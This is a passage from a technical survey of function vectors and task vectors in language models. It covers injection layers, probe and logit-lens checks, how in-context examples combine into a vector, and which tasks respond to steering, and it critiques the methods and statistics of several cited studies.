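Nadaf next trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to predict the answer from hidden states, and tested it on new inputs. An identical probe trained on shuffled answers served as a control. In five of the ten cases, the probe found the answer and clearly beat its control. For first letters in the chat version of Gemma, the probe had the right letter in its top ten 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control. For capitals in the base version of Llama, the figures were 40% and 12.5%, though the test set had only 18 countries.

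In five of the ten cases, then, information about the answer was present. Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder, but the probe can't establish that. Three of them involve the colours of objects, and there are only about eight colours. A probe with ten guesses can score highly without using any information about the object, as the control did, so the test can't show whether the answer is present on this task.

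Another of the five is synonyms in the chat version of Mistral, where the probe scored 5%. The same kind of probe scored 0% on plurals in Gemma, even though the simpler logit lens found 80% or more of them. The probe probably failed there because it has to name words that were never among its training answers, so we can learn little from its low score on synonyms.

### Does Mistral work differently?

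Nadaf also applied the lens after adding the vector. In the chat version of Mistral, the share of object colours that the lens detected rose from 1% to 92%. In the base version of Llama, the lens detected no more than 7.8% of capitals at any later layer after the capitals vector was added. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Mistral add information about the answer to the hidden state, while vectors in Llama and Gemma redirect attention or feed-forward blocks in ways that the lens can't detect.

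The Llama result is strange, because at the last layer the lens shows the model's actual prediction for the next word. If steering made the capital the next word 88% of the time, the lens should find it there at least as often. The results may differ because the steering score counts a capital anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens score counts only its first token in the next position. The model might have produced another word first. The tokens may also be mismatched, since "Paris" with and without a preceding space are usually different tokens. Either problem would make the lens miss the capital for reasons unrelated to hidden channels.

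The difference between families isn't consistent either. In the chat version of Mistral, the vector for capitals barely changed what the lens could detect. In all six models, steering accuracy tended to be higher on tasks with larger changes under the lens, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.88. Llama's correlations were above 0.8, so its vectors often make answers visible. Llama and Mistral differ mainly on the few tasks where the lens had failed to begin with.

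### How firm are the counts?

Nadaf's definition of steerable uses average accuracy over eight wordings of each task, but the published counts match the accuracy of the best wording. For example, naming the category a word belongs to counts as steerable in the base version of Llama because one wording reached 40%, while the average was 8.5%. Applying the stated rule to Nadaf's own averages gives a different picture:

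| Steering works | Lens finds the answer | Published count | Count from average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 58 | 53 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 9 |
| No | Yes | 3 | 8 |
| No | No | 1 | 2 |

The number of steerable-only cases hardly changes, but the number of decodable-only cases rises from 3 to 8. The claim that steerable-only cases are much more common than decodable-only ones therefore depends on using the best wording. Reporting only the best layer and strength also makes it easier for a task to pass the 10% mark.

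Nadaf counts 14 steerable-only cases in the section on the tuned lens, but 10 in the main count. The four extra cases probably all come from the task of reversing a phrase's sentiment. For that task, the main count uses whether the state leans positive or negative, not the answer's first token. By that measure, the lens was right every time in the base version of Llama, while steering reached at most 14%. This contradicts Nadaf's statement that steering equals or beats the lens for every task on every model.

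In the few clear cases that remain, a vector produces answers that the logit lens can't detect beforehand. These cases fit the idea that the vector holds an instruction, but Todd's antonyms and query-specific word changes are better evidence for it.

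## At which layer does the injection work?

To see how much the injection layer matters, a researcher can add the same function vector at one layer at a time and record the accuracy. The curve usually has the same shape. Accuracy is high when the vector enters in an early or middle layer, and it falls steeply, to almost nothing, when the vector enters in a late one. Todd and colleagues found this in GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and three sizes of Llama 2. For their main results they used a layer about a third of the way up:

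| Model | Layers | Layer used | Where accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | 9 | About two-thirds of the way up |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 14 | Around layers 20–25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 26 | After about layer 48 |

The fall is sharpest in the largest models, perhaps partly because it starts from a higher point. At the layers in the table, the vector works better in Llama 2 70B than in GPT-J. Tasks whose answer is already in the prompt, such as picking the first item of a list, are a partial exception. Their curves are fairly flat in GPT-J, but in Llama 2 70B they often drop near layer 48 like the rest.

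Hendel and colleagues, who replace the hidden state, found that performance peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all three LLaMA models, although the models have 32, 40 and 60 layers. Layer 15, for example, is almost halfway up the smallest model but only a quarter of the way up the largest. A rule that gives the best layer as a fraction of depth may therefore not work for replacement.

Nadaf gives the best layer for mean-difference vectors on several tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over eight wordings. The last column of the table below gives the first layer at which the right answer appears in the logit lens's top ten at least 10% of the time.

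| Task | Version of Llama | Best injection layer (of 32) | Answer first readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Chat | 5.2 | 30 |
| Capitals | Base | 6.5 | Never |
| Plurals | Base | 8.0 | 24 |
| Past tense | Chat | 13.8 | 24 |

The best injection layers come well before the layers where the model's answer normally becomes readable through the lens. The lens readings come from runs without the vector, so the gap between the two columns doesn't measure how many layers an injected vector takes to act.

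Nadaf's abstract gives the best layers as 2 to 8, but the average best layer across all tasks is later: 11.4 and 11.5 for the two versions of Llama, 13.2 of 32 for Mistral and 21.3 of 42 for Gemma, or 36% to 51% of the depth. The best layer is also poorly defined for easy tasks. On plurals, the base version of Llama reached 100% with six of the eight wordings, so several layers may have tied for best.

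### Why a late injection fails

An added vector can affect the output in two ways. It stays in the residual stream all the way to the output matrix, and it changes what the later layers compute. If $v$ enters after layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers, the final state at that position is

$$h'_L = h_L + v + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \Delta_k$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the change in what layer $k$ adds to the stream. The term $v$ is the same wherever the vector enters. Only the sum varies, because a later injection leaves fewer layers to respond, and after the last layer the sum is empty. So if a vector works at layer 9 of GPT-J and fails near the top, its success at layer 9 must depend on how the later layers respond to it.

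Todd and colleagues similarly conclude that the vector triggers a non-linear computation in the middle layers. After "big →", those layers would have to compute the opposite of "big". A vector added after those layers can't affect what they compute.

Word-vector offsets like those of Merullo and colleagues, by contrast, work best in late layers. Such an offset moves the state directly towards the answer, so it needs little further processing by the layers above. Late layers therefore probably do respond to some injections. The comparison is loose, though, because Merullo and colleagues injected their vectors at several layers at once.

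If late injections fail because too little computation remains, injection should work at later layers for tasks that need less computation. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* has some evidence on this from small transformers trained on numerical tasks. When the task was a linear function, $y = w \cdot x$, the best layer for copying the hidden state was usually the second of three. Once the model has worked out $w$, only a multiplication remains. For $y = \sin(w \cdot x)$, the best layer was usually the third of six, which leaves more layers for computing the sine. But the two models also differ in depth, and for a third task, modular arithmetic, the best layer was usually the fifth.

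The same paper shows that the drop at later layers can be avoided. It adds a second training objective that rewards the model for performing the task from a state copied at a layer fixed in advance. In eight-layer models with that layer set to 1, 3, 5 or 7, the copied state did nearly as well as a full set of examples, except when the layer was one of the first. So where a vector works depends on where the model learned to do the computation. Without this training, a model's later layers may have learned to do something else.

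### Could the vector be the wrong size, or in the wrong form?

The equation doesn't explain why injecting the vector at late layers has so little effect. The model may have already done the relevant computation by then, but there are two other possible explanations. Hidden states usually grow in norm as layers add to them, so a vector of fixed norm makes up a smaller share of a late state and has less influence after normalisation. Late layers may also represent the task along different directions from the middle layers, where most of the function-vector heads are. In either of these cases, the late layers might be able to perform the task if the vector had the right norm and direction.

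Nadaf's experiment indirectly checks both. It injected each vector at the same layer the vector came from, so its form should have matched, and it covered a wide range of strengths. The best layers were still, on average, in or near the first half of the model.

This is probably not strong evidence against either explanation, because what a mean-difference vector contains likely changes with depth. Near the top of the model, the state at the end of an antonym prompt should mostly reflect that prompt's answer, such as "small". An average over 15 prompts blends 15 answers and doesn't particularly favor the right one for a new query. A mean-difference vector from a late layer could therefore fail even if its size and form were perfect.

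Nadaf also reports that rescaling a layer's states to resemble the final ones reduced the error by a larger percentage in later layers, and infers that the mismatch in form grows with depth. The measurement doesn't show this, because early states may differ from the final ones in ways that rescaling can't fix.

There is better evidence that form matters to some degree. Distributed injection, which adds each head's output at its own layer, clearly beat the summed vector in the newer models that Pham and colleagues tested. This difference would be hard to explain if every layer represented the task identically.

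A cleaner test would add the vector at layer 9 of GPT-J and subtract it at layer 20. If the model still gave the right answer, the layers in between must have done the essential computation. Until someone runs this test, the most likely explanation for the curve is that the computation has already finished, though the curve alone doesn't prove it. Part of the support comes from work without any injection, in which Sia and colleagues found that LLaMA 7B largely stops needing its translation examples by about the middle of the model.

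### A late replacement can copy the answer

When a researcher replaces the hidden state instead of adding to it, the results at both ends of the network are known in advance. At the embedding layer of models such as LLaMA and GPT-J, the arrow token has the same vector in every prompt, so replacing it has no effect and accuracy is the same as for the bare query. After the last layer, the replaced state alone determines the next word, so the model outputs the same word it would have output after the source prompt. If that prompt ended in "Plum →", the model outputs "purple" for every query, including corn and lemons.

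Injection works at intermediate layers. The injected state must come from a layer late enough to contain the task but early enough that the state isn't yet specific to one answer. Enough layers must also remain after the injection for the model to retrieve the new query from its token position.

In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested function vectors, which are added to a model's activations, and task vectors, which replace them. They used GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. When the task was to pick out the negating word in a sentence, function vectors worked best in the middle layers and task vectors in late ones, which is surprising given the results above. Accuracy was about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. Neither kind of vector did as well on the harder task of finding which words the negation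 affects.

Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest two reasons for the difference. A whole hidden state may contain more abstract information, which would suit the later layers. Replacing the hidden state also overwrites what earlier layers have computed, while adding a vector leaves it in place.

The second reason describes a real advantage, but removing a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one, and the replacement also removes information about the query. A late replacement leaves few layers to recover that information, so one would expect it to do worse than a late addition, if anything.

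The choice of task suggests a simpler explanation. The sentences used only three negating words: "not", "no" and "n't". If the source prompt's answer was "not", a late replacement would make the model say "not" every time, which is correct for every sentence that contains "not". The scores also covered only sentences that the model had answered correctly when given ten examples. If the model tended to say "not" with those examples, this filter would have kept a larger share of the sentences whose answer was "not", and always saying "not" would have scored even higher.

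The late peak may therefore come from a copied answer rather than from the model performing the task. One check would be to end the source prompt with a sentence whose negating word differs from the one in the test sentence. Copying would hardly help on tasks with many possible answers, such as antonyms.

### Heads that sit above the injection layer

GPT-J's function vector is added at layer 9, but some of the attention heads whose outputs make it up are in later layers, including one in layer 24. This is possible because the outputs are averages recorded in earlier runs, so the model doesn't have to compute them during the new one. It is unclear why layer 10 can use the output of a head in layer 24.

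Moving the outputs to an earlier layer seems to hurt performance little in GPT-J, where the summed vector does about as well as distributed injection. Todd and colleagues found that the two methods did equally well on all six tasks with shuffled-label prompts. But distributed injection has no single injection layer to vary, so it can't be used to show the drop in performance at late layers.

The head in layer 24 remains odd because patching it at its own layer raised the probability of right answers, which put it on the list, yet the summed vector has almost no effect that late. The head may work differently from the others, perhaps by making the task's typical answers more likely, which could require little further processing in later layers. It is also one of three heads in the top ten that behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens, though its score of 0.31 is well below the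 other two, at 0.49 and 0.56. Leaving it out of the sum would show whether the vector still works at layer 9 without it.

### Choosing a layer without the test data

A fixed rule, such as injecting a third of the way through the model, requires no search over layers. Todd and colleagues adopted this rule because it worked well in practice, so it isn't entirely independent of their results. It can also miss the best layer in other models. In Gemma-2-9B it would give layer 14, whereas Nadaf's vectors did best at around layer 21 on average.

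The alternative is to try every layer on development queries, as Hendel and colleagues do. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* turns this into a formula, which in simplified notation is

$$\ell^* = \arg\min_\ell \sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{loss}\big(y_j,\; M(x_j;\, \theta_j^\ell)\big)$$

Here $x_j$ is a query and $y_j$ is its correct answer. The state $\theta_j^\ell$ comes from layer $\ell$ of the $j$-th prompt with examples, and $M(x_j; \theta_j^\ell)$ is the model's prediction when that state is inserted at the same layer of a run on the query alone. Most of the paper's experiments use $N = 50$. For a language model, a loss based on the correct answer's probability is more sensitive than accuracy, because it improves as that probability rises, even if another word is still more likely.

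The formula protects against overfitting only if the $N$ queries are not used in the final test. Nadaf instead reports the best accuracy over all layers and strengths on the same 50 test prompts. Suppose that 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 50%. With 50 prompts, the standard error of each score is about 7 points, and if the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 63% on average. The settings share the same prompts, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, but the reported accuracy is still biased upward.

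It is safer to divide the queries into three groups before any injection: one for making the vector, one for choosing the layer and strength, and one for the final test. If several neighbouring layers score about the same on the second group, the middle of that range is a better choice than the highest-scoring layer, which may be ahead only because of a few lucky prompts. The researcher then runs the third group once, at the chosen layer and strength.

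## How do the examples in a prompt add up to a vector?

Most of the vectors described so far are averages over many prompts, so they don't show how the examples in a single prompt produce a vector. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* uses a separate function vector for each prompt and measures how much each example contributes to it.

To isolate one example, the researchers block the last token's attention to everything except that example and the query. The heads then produce a vector $v_i$ that depends on example $i$ alone. The researchers look for weights $w_i$ that rebuild the full vector:

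$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weights must be the same for every prompt of a task. In Gemma-2-2B, with three or five examples, the rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones on all ten tasks. They also worked when injected into zero-shot prompts, with a recovered accuracy of at least 97%, according to the conference slides for *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. The match was less close with 20 examples. In a check on two tasks and two models, the rebuilt vectors achieved 82% to 112% of the real vectors' accuracy.

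An attention head's output is a weighted average by construction. If a head gives 20% of its attention to one example and 80% to another, its output is 0.2 times the vector it computes from the first plus 0.8 times the vector it computes from the second. But attention depends on the words in each prompt, so this doesn't guarantee that one set of weights will fit all prompts, or that one weight per example will suit all 20 heads in the sum.

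The high similarity is still less impressive than it looks, because rebuilding each vector from the example vectors of other prompts for the same task often gave a cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.85. Most of the match therefore comes from what all examples of a task have in common, and only the rest depends on the particular examples in the prompt.

### The path from an example to the last token

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced which token positions have to exchange information in the same model. To cut the connection between two positions, they replaced the information the later position receives from the earlier one with what it would receive in a prompt of random words. They studied five tasks: copying a word, capitalising it, naming a country's capital, forming a past tense and naming an athlete's sport.

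In the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", the simplest route carries information from "France" to "Paris", from "Japan" to "Tokyo", and from both answers and "Peru" to the last arrow. With only these connections, the model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on the capitals and capitalisation tasks.

The missing part was communication between examples. Once information could also flow from "France" to "Japan" and from "Paris" to "Tokyo", the model recovered at least 90% of its normal accuracy on the capitals task with ten examples. Similar links, chosen separately for each task, had the same effect on the other tasks. The examples exchange information mainly in the lower half of the model, and the last token collects the results in the middle and upper layers, mostly through the function-vector heads.

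To find out what information the last token takes from the answers, Bakalova and colleagues replaced it with information from other prompts. Information from other correct pairs, such as "China → Beijing", did not hurt performance, so the specific words don't matter. Information from mismatched pairs, such as "France → London", made the model fail on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, which matches athletes to sports, the model kept over 90% of its accuracy even when the examples gave athletes the wrong sports. That task only required the information that athletes go with sports, which may be why wrong labels sometimes do little damage.

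The links between examples mostly carry coarser information, such as that the inputs are countries and the answers are cities. Without this information, the model often copied a word from the prompt.

When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the vectors that determine attention with ones from other correct prompts, accuracy changed very little. This suggests that the model doesn't need the last token to attend most to the examples that resemble the query, contrary to what some theories of in-context learning assume.

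### When some examples are ambiguous

The pair "put → put" could be an example of either forming the past tense or copying a word. Bakalova and colleagues built past-tense prompts in which seven of the ten examples were ambiguous like this. The full model still answered 95% correctly. With only the simplest route, accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 93% on ordinary past-tense prompts. It rose to 89.9% with a larger set of links between examples.

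The links could help in two ways. They could carry the information that the task is past tense from a clear example, such as "make → made", to the ambiguous ones, or they could change the model's representations of the clear examples so that these outweigh the ambiguous ones. Bakalova and colleagues replaced what the last token reads from the ambiguous examples with what it reads in prompts where every example is ambiguous, and accuracy hardly changed. But accuracy fell sharply when they replaced what it reads from the clear examples, even if the replacement came from prompts where every example was clear. This suggests that the representation of a clear example changes when ambiguous ones are present, and that the model relies on that change.

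The change could affect routing (where an attention head attends) or content (what the head moves from there). The head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position, which determines where it attends, and then moves value vectors from those positions. (The query vector is not the prompt's query, which is the word the model has to answer for.) A clear example could therefore get a key that attracts more attention, or a value that represents the task better.

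*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* gives evidence on both by comparing the normal model with one in which examples can't read from each other, fitting the weights $w_i$ in each case. In the ambiguous prompts below, only examples 2 and 4 are clear.

| Task | Examples can read each other | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | $w_4$ | $w_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | No | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
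| Capitals | Yes | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Past tense, ambiguous | No | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Past tense, ambiguous | Yes | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

When the examples are isolated, later ones tend to get more weight. When attention between examples is allowed, the weight in the ambiguous prompts moves to the clear examples. The high weight on example 2 is weak evidence for this, because it also has the highest weight in the normal model on four of the five ordinary tasks. (The published weights for the fifth duplicate another task's and are probably a mistake.) Example 4 is more convincing because its weight is 0.37 to 0.50 on the five ambiguous tasks and no more than 0.28 on those four ordinary ones.

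Letting the examples attend to each other also shifts the function-vector heads' attention toward the clear ones. In past-tense prompts with three clear examples out of ten, those three received 32% of the heads' attention when the examples were isolated and 61% when they could attend to each other.

To separate routing from content, the researchers took the query and key vectors from one version of the model and the value vectors from either the same version or the other. Let $F(a, b)$ be the accuracy of the resulting function vector, where $a$ is 1 if the queries and keys come from the normal model and 0 if they come from the model with isolated examples, and $b$ does the same for the values. Routing's share of the improvement is its average effect under the two kinds of content:

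$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

The share for content, $\phi_V$, is calculated the same way with the two roles swapped. In an invented example, accuracy is 0.30 with neither change, 0.50 with normal routing only, 0.35 with normal content only, and 0.60 with both. Routing's share is then (0.20 + 0.25)/2 = 0.225 and content's is (0.05 + 0.10)/2 = 0.075, which add up to the full gain of 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30.

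The researchers calculated both shares for six Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion weights. On ambiguous tasks, routing added at least 5 percentage points in 146 of 180 settings, and content added that much in 56. Content sometimes lowered accuracy. On ordinary tasks, there were 48 of 90 settings in which neither added 5 points, so letting examples read each other matters mainly when some of them are ambiguous. Each accuracy is the best over several layers and strengths, and the split might differ for a vector injected at one fixed layer and strength.

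The examples also affect the last token's query vector, which determines the keys that token matches. In one ambiguous task, the function vector's accuracy was 0.52. It fell to 0.19 when the query vector came from a prompt with examples of an unrelated task, but only to 0.39 when it came from a prompt with a different query word. Capitalisation was an exception, because the query word mattered more than the examples.

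### Learning to add a number

In most word tasks, such as naming capitals, the query hints at the answer. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a family of tasks in which the model has to add a constant $k$ to the number in the query, and the query provides no information about $k$. If the examples are "5 → 12" and "31 → 38", then $k$ is 7, and the query "20 →" should give 27.

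They used Llama-3-8B-instruct, values of $k$ from 1 to 30, and five examples per prompt. Instead of ranking heads one at a time, they gave each of the model's 1,024 heads a coefficient $c_h$ between 0 and 1 and trained all the coefficients together:

$$v_k(c) = \sum_h c_h \bar{h}_k, \qquad \mathcal{L}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{k,x}\big[\ell(x,\, x+k;\, v_k(c))\big] + \lambda \sum_h c_h$$

Here $\bar{h}_k$ is a head's average output on prompts that add $k$, and $\ell$ is the model's error on the query $x$ after injecting $v_k(c)$. The last term penalises every coefficient above zero, so the training discards heads that contribute little. The summed outputs of the 33 heads it kept gave 85% accuracy on zero-shot prompts, compared with 87% for prompts with real examples. The top 33 heads by average indirect effect, the ranking that Todd and colleagues use, reached only 31%.

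Many of those 33 heads might only convey that the answer should be a number. To test this, Hu and colleagues replaced the output of each of 30 heads with that head's average over all values of $k$, which removes only the information about $k$. Accuracy was still 79%, so the other three heads, two in layer 15 and one in layer 13, supplied nearly all of the vector's information about $k$.

The model depends less on these heads when the prompt contains real examples. With five examples, removing the heads' information about $k$ lowered accuracy from 87% to 43%, while removing it from three other selected heads usually made almost no difference. An accuracy of 43% is still far above guessing, so some information about $k$ must also reach the answer by other routes.

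Each head's output has 128 numbers, but six directions account for 97% of the variation between values of $k$. Keeping only those six in each head reduced accuracy from 79% to 76%. As $k$ increases, the output moves along these directions in waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. The table shows how two such waves, $\cos(2\pi k/10)$ and $\cos(2\pi k/50)$, can together identify a number:

| $k$ | Period 10 | Period 50 |
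|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.31 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 17 | −0.31 | −0.54 |
| 27 | −0.31 | −0.97 |

The wave with period 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so it can only convey the last digit. The wave with period 50 distinguishes those three numbers but barely distinguishes 7 from 8. Hu and colleagues found that the four directions with short periods carry the units digit and the two with long periods carry the tens. When they kept only the short-period directions, the model usually got the last digit right even when the whole answer was wrong. Removing those directions ruined the model's accuracy on the last digit.

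To see what each example contributes, they split a head's output at the last token into parts, one for each token $t$ that it reads from:

$$h = \sum_t \alpha_t\, O V z_t$$

The head's attention to the token is $\alpha_t$, the token's hidden state is $z_t$, and the matrices $O$ and $V$ turn that state into the head's output. Within the six directions, the largest contributions came from the answer tokens, such as "12" in "5 → 12". Each contribution pointed most strongly towards the difference between that answer and its input, here 7. This was true even in a prompt whose examples used different values of $k$. So the subtraction has already happened at an answer token's position before the head attends to it, and the head only averages the results.

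The examples' contributions depend on one another. Hu and colleagues measured how strongly each answer token signalled the right $k$ and correlated the five signals over 100 prompts. For the most important head, the ten pairwise correlations added up to about −1.7 on average. If we scale each signal to a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 5 + 2 × (−1.7) = 1.6, so it varies much less from prompt to prompt than the sum of five independent signals, which would have a variance of 5.

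They interpret this as self-correction, in which later examples counteract errors in earlier ones. The correlations fit that explanation but don't establish it. Corrupting one early example's signal and checking whether the later ones compensate would be a more convincing test.

Averaging over prompts can also make a vector more reliable than any single prompt. Llama-3.2-3B scored 64% with five examples, but 95% with a vector that took its information about $k$ from a single head, at five times its normal strength. The method worked much worse on Qwen-2.5-7B, where three heads gave 29% accuracy, compared with 91% for real examples. Only one of those heads showed the waves, perhaps because Qwen splits numbers into separate digits.

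### What more examples add

A head's attention shares always add up to one, so ten examples of adding 7 don't produce a signal ten times as strong as one example does. If more examples strengthen the vector, they must either draw attention away from other tokens or make each example's state clearer.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) measured how the signal grows with the number of examples. The task used arbitrary tokens in patterns such as ABA, where the third token repeats the first. Gemma-2-2B completed this pattern correctly 17% of the time after one example and 99% after ten. The model used largely the same heads throughout, but their causal effect grew up to eightfold. When Wessel copied these heads' outputs from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts, accuracy rose from 17% to 88%.

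Copying outputs into a zero-shot prompt raised accuracy from 1% to 56%, and injecting a function vector at 25 times its normal size raised it to 86%. Accuracy with the vector fell to 13% when Wessel disabled the later heads that retrieve the answer token. The experiments don't distinguish between the two ways the signal could grow, but Bakalova's results make it likely that the examples' own states become clearer as information passes between them.

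### Recognising the task and choosing the answer

To label a film review using the examples in a prompt, a model has to identify "positive" and "negative" as the possible answers, then choose the right one. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for separate attention heads that do these two jobs, which they call task recognition and task learning.

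Each possible label has a row in the output matrix $W_U$, and together these rows span a small subspace. A head's recognition score is the length of the part of its output $a$ that lies in this subspace. Its learning score is

$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot \big(W_U^{y^*} - W_U^{y'}\big)}{\lVert \operatorname{Proj}(a) \rVert}$$

where $y^*$ is the correct label, $y'$ is a wrong one and the denominator is the recognition score. Suppose there are two labels whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. A head whose output is 3 along both has a recognition score of 4.2 but a learning score of 0, because it promotes both labels equally. A head whose output is 1 along the correct label and 0 along the other has a score of 1 on both measures.

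Yang and colleagues ran tests on seven text-classification datasets, mainly using Llama3-8B with eight examples per prompt. Normally, almost all the model's answers were among the labels in the examples. Disabling the top 3% of heads for recognition reduced that share to about 20%. Disabling the top 3% for learning reduced it by only about 10%, but lowered accuracy by about 30%. In the second case, the model still mostly answered with one of the labels but chose the wrong one more often.

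They also scrambled the letters of the example texts, so that the model could no longer learn which texts go with which label. Disabling the learning heads then made little difference. When they instead replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as 0 and 1, disabling the recognition heads did much less harm than before. These results support the idea that the two groups work independently. The second result also suggests that the recognition heads depend on particular label words, since heads that recognised any set of labels should still have mattered.

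For the steering test, the outputs of each group of heads were summed and injected into prompts without examples. On classification, the vector from recognition heads restored accuracy to about the level reached with examples, and the vector from learning heads helped less. A recognition vector needn't favour the correct label. The model already associates praise with "positive", so limiting its answers to the two labels may be enough, as with a vector that promotes all capital cities.

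The ranking reversed when the task was to write a short positive or negative film review, which has no fixed set of answers. The vector from learning heads got the highest ratings for coherence and for matching the requested sentiment. Another language model gave the ratings, and the example reviews were also machine-written, so this is weaker evidence than the classification scores. Still, it is a reason to expect the best heads for building a vector to depend on whether the task has a fixed set of answers.

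### When do such vectors form?

A model can learn from examples without forming a vector that a researcher can copy. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* shows this with small transformers trained from scratch on linear functions. In a three-layer model, a copied hidden state gave an average squared error of about 0.25 on a new input, compared with 1.2 for guessing. In eight-layer models, the copied state was nearly useless, although the models could still do the task when given examples. The deeper models seem to spread the information over several layers, so no single state holds enough of it.

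The layout of the training prompts mattered too. A vector formed when inputs and outputs alternated after a special opening token, but not when a separator stood between each input and its output, as the arrow does in Hendel's prompts. The researchers suggest that an arrow is a natural place for a language model to summarise the task because the model has already learned what arrows mean from ordinary text, whereas the small models had not learned this beforehand.

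In some models, the vector was clearest after about four examples and then faded as more were added, even though the models' own predictions did not get worse.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, set out conditions under which a hidden state splits into a task part and a token part. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden sources, such as rolls of a biased die, where the "task" is the die that produced the rolls. After a long sequence, the split is

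$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \theta_z + \nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average state at position $t$, $\theta_z$ is the task vector for source $z$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ depends only on the current token. Earlier in the sequence, when the source is still uncertain, the task part is a mixture of the known task vectors:

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_k \theta_k + \nu_{s_t}, \qquad \beta_k \approx P(z = k \mid s_{\leq t})$$

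Each weight $\beta_k$ is close to the probability that source $k$ produced the sequence. Suppose two dice are equally likely to be the source, and the first rolls a six half the time while the second rolls a six a tenth of the time. After a single six, the probability of the first die is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 5/6, so its task vector should have a weight of 5/6. After two sixes, the weight should be 25/26.

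This could explain why attention shifts towards clear examples. The pair "make → made" is correct if the task is past tense and wrong if it is copying, so one such pair should be enough to tell the two tasks apart, however many pairs like "put → put" surround it. A plain average over ten examples would give that pair a weight of only a tenth. Moving attention to the clear examples brings the average closer to the result the probabilities imply. However, Yan's models differ greatly from the language models in the ambiguity experiments, so this connection is only a plausible guess.

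The mixture formula fits best in the middle layers. One model was trained on Markov chains in which the next token depends on both the source and the current token. By its last layer, the state was no longer a simple sum of a task part and a token part, as one would expect if the state is turning into a prediction.

With enough variety in the training data, the models handled tasks absent from training by using directions nearly perpendicular to the known task vectors. In the Markov-chain models, erasing the task-vector directions removed all of the gain from context on the main training tasks but only 13% of the gain on new ones. Erasing the other directions removed 2% of the gain on the main training tasks and almost 100% on new ones. A vector averaged from familiar tasks may therefore contain little of what a model uses to learn an unfamiliar one.

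Yan and colleagues found a similar arrangement in pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using 12 of Todd's word tasks. As examples accumulated, the hidden states moved towards the task's own vector. With unnatural variants of the tasks, which were unlikely to have appeared in training, the states stayed nearly perpendicular to the known vectors. The fit was best in the middle layers for 11 of the 12 models. These results are only observational, because Yan and colleagues did not inject or erase anything in the pretrained models.

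The split fails when no short summary of the sequence is enough to predict what comes next. In one experiment, each sequence hid a fixed string of balanced brackets among random tokens. Predicting a closing bracket may require information about brackets far back in the sequence. At the positions that required this, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the hidden state. The model was storing the whole series of brackets so far, so its states never settled around a single vector for the task.

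## Which tasks and which models respond?

Vectors work best for short, regular changes to a single word, such as forming a plural. Todd and colleagues tested six main tasks and 34 others, such as naming a landmark's country, translating into German, and finding the one fruit in a list that otherwise contains only animals. The vectors averaged 46.1% accuracy in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B on bare queries, and 80.4% and 93.0% on prompts with shuffled labels.

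Four tasks barely responded in GPT-J: lowercasing a word's first letter, naming an athlete's sport, giving a synonym, and judging the sentiment of a film review. The lowercasing result is odd, because GPT-J reached 70.5% on capitalising the same list of words. Todd and colleagues left out tasks that GPT-J couldn't learn from examples, so the averages don't measure how well steering works on those tasks.

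Nadaf's results cover 12 tasks and six models, and include queries that the models got wrong even when given examples. Nadaf wrote down an expected accuracy for each task before running the experiments.

| Task | Expected | Worst model | Best model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 0.30–0.50 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Past tense | 0.35–0.55 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| English to Spanish | 0.25–0.50 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
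| Antonym | 0.45–0.60 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Country to capital | 0.40–0.65 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| First letter | 0.05–0.20 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Colour of an object | 0.30–0.55 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Hypernym (dog → animal) | 0.25–0.45 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| To uppercase | 0.00–0.05 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Synonym | 0.20–0.40 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Spell a word backwards | 0.00–0.08 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
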